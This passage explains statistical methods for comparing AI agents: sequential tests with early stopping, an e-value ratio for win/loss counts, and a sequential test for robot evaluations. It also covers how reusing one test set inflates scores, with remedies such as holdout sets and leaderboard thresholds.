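Sequential tests let the evaluator look at results early while still controlling the error rate. Medical trials have long used two such tests, both with a fixed number of looks. For five looks, Pocock's rule requires the gap to exceed 2.41 standard errors at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look, so stopping early requires very strong evidence, but the final threshold is close to that of an ordinary test. A's lead of 2.24 standard errors after 200 episodes would be significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock, so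 the evaluator must choose the rule in advance.

Other tests allow a look after every episode. For successes and failures, the evaluator can follow the ratio

*E* = 2^*n* / ( (*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *n*_A) ),

where *n* is the number of disagreements so far, *n*_A is the number that A won, and C counts the ways to choose *n*_A of the *n*. If the agents are equally good, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the evaluator continues. The split of 34 to 18 gives an *E* of only about 2. If A kept winning the same share of the disagreements, *E* would reach 20 after about 108 of them, or some 415 episodes. The freedom to stop at any time therefore has a real price.

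Robot evaluations have the most to gain from sequential tests, because a person often has to reset the scene after each trial and many studies run only 10 to 50 trials. David Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test for such evaluations in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). They point out that it is easy to produce false positives by accident when extending an ordinary test with a few more trials. Their test uses few trials when the difference is obvious and more when it is subtle. In their experiments, it needed fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

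### Reusing one test set over many rounds

Teams often repeat the same selection for months during development. A team changes a prompt, runs the 200 episodes, keeps the change if the score rises, and tries another. After 100 changes that make no real difference, the best score will be about 6 points too high on average. The bootstrap can't detect this bias because every resample comes from the same 200 episodes that guided the choices.

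The inflation shrinks with the size of the test set and grows only slowly with the number of rounds. With 50,000 episodes, the same 100 useless changes would add about 0.4 points, far less than on a private set of 200. This may explain why reuse has done less damage to some famous benchmarks than statisticians feared. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but models that scored higher on the old test generally still scored higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drops mainly to the new images being slightly harder.

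The simplest remedy is to use one set of episodes for development, as often as the team likes, and keep another for the final comparison, ideally run once. If the team changes the agent after seeing the final result and runs the comparison again, the second set has become a development set too. If the team logs every run, readers can see how many rounds there were, and the team can treat them as one family of comparisons.

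Organizers of public leaderboards can limit how much people learn from each submission, even though they can't control how often people submit. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 that a leaderboard show a new score only when it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, so that developers can't build on small lucky gains. Where new episodes are easy to produce, as with many software agents, regularly replacing the test set is more reliable.
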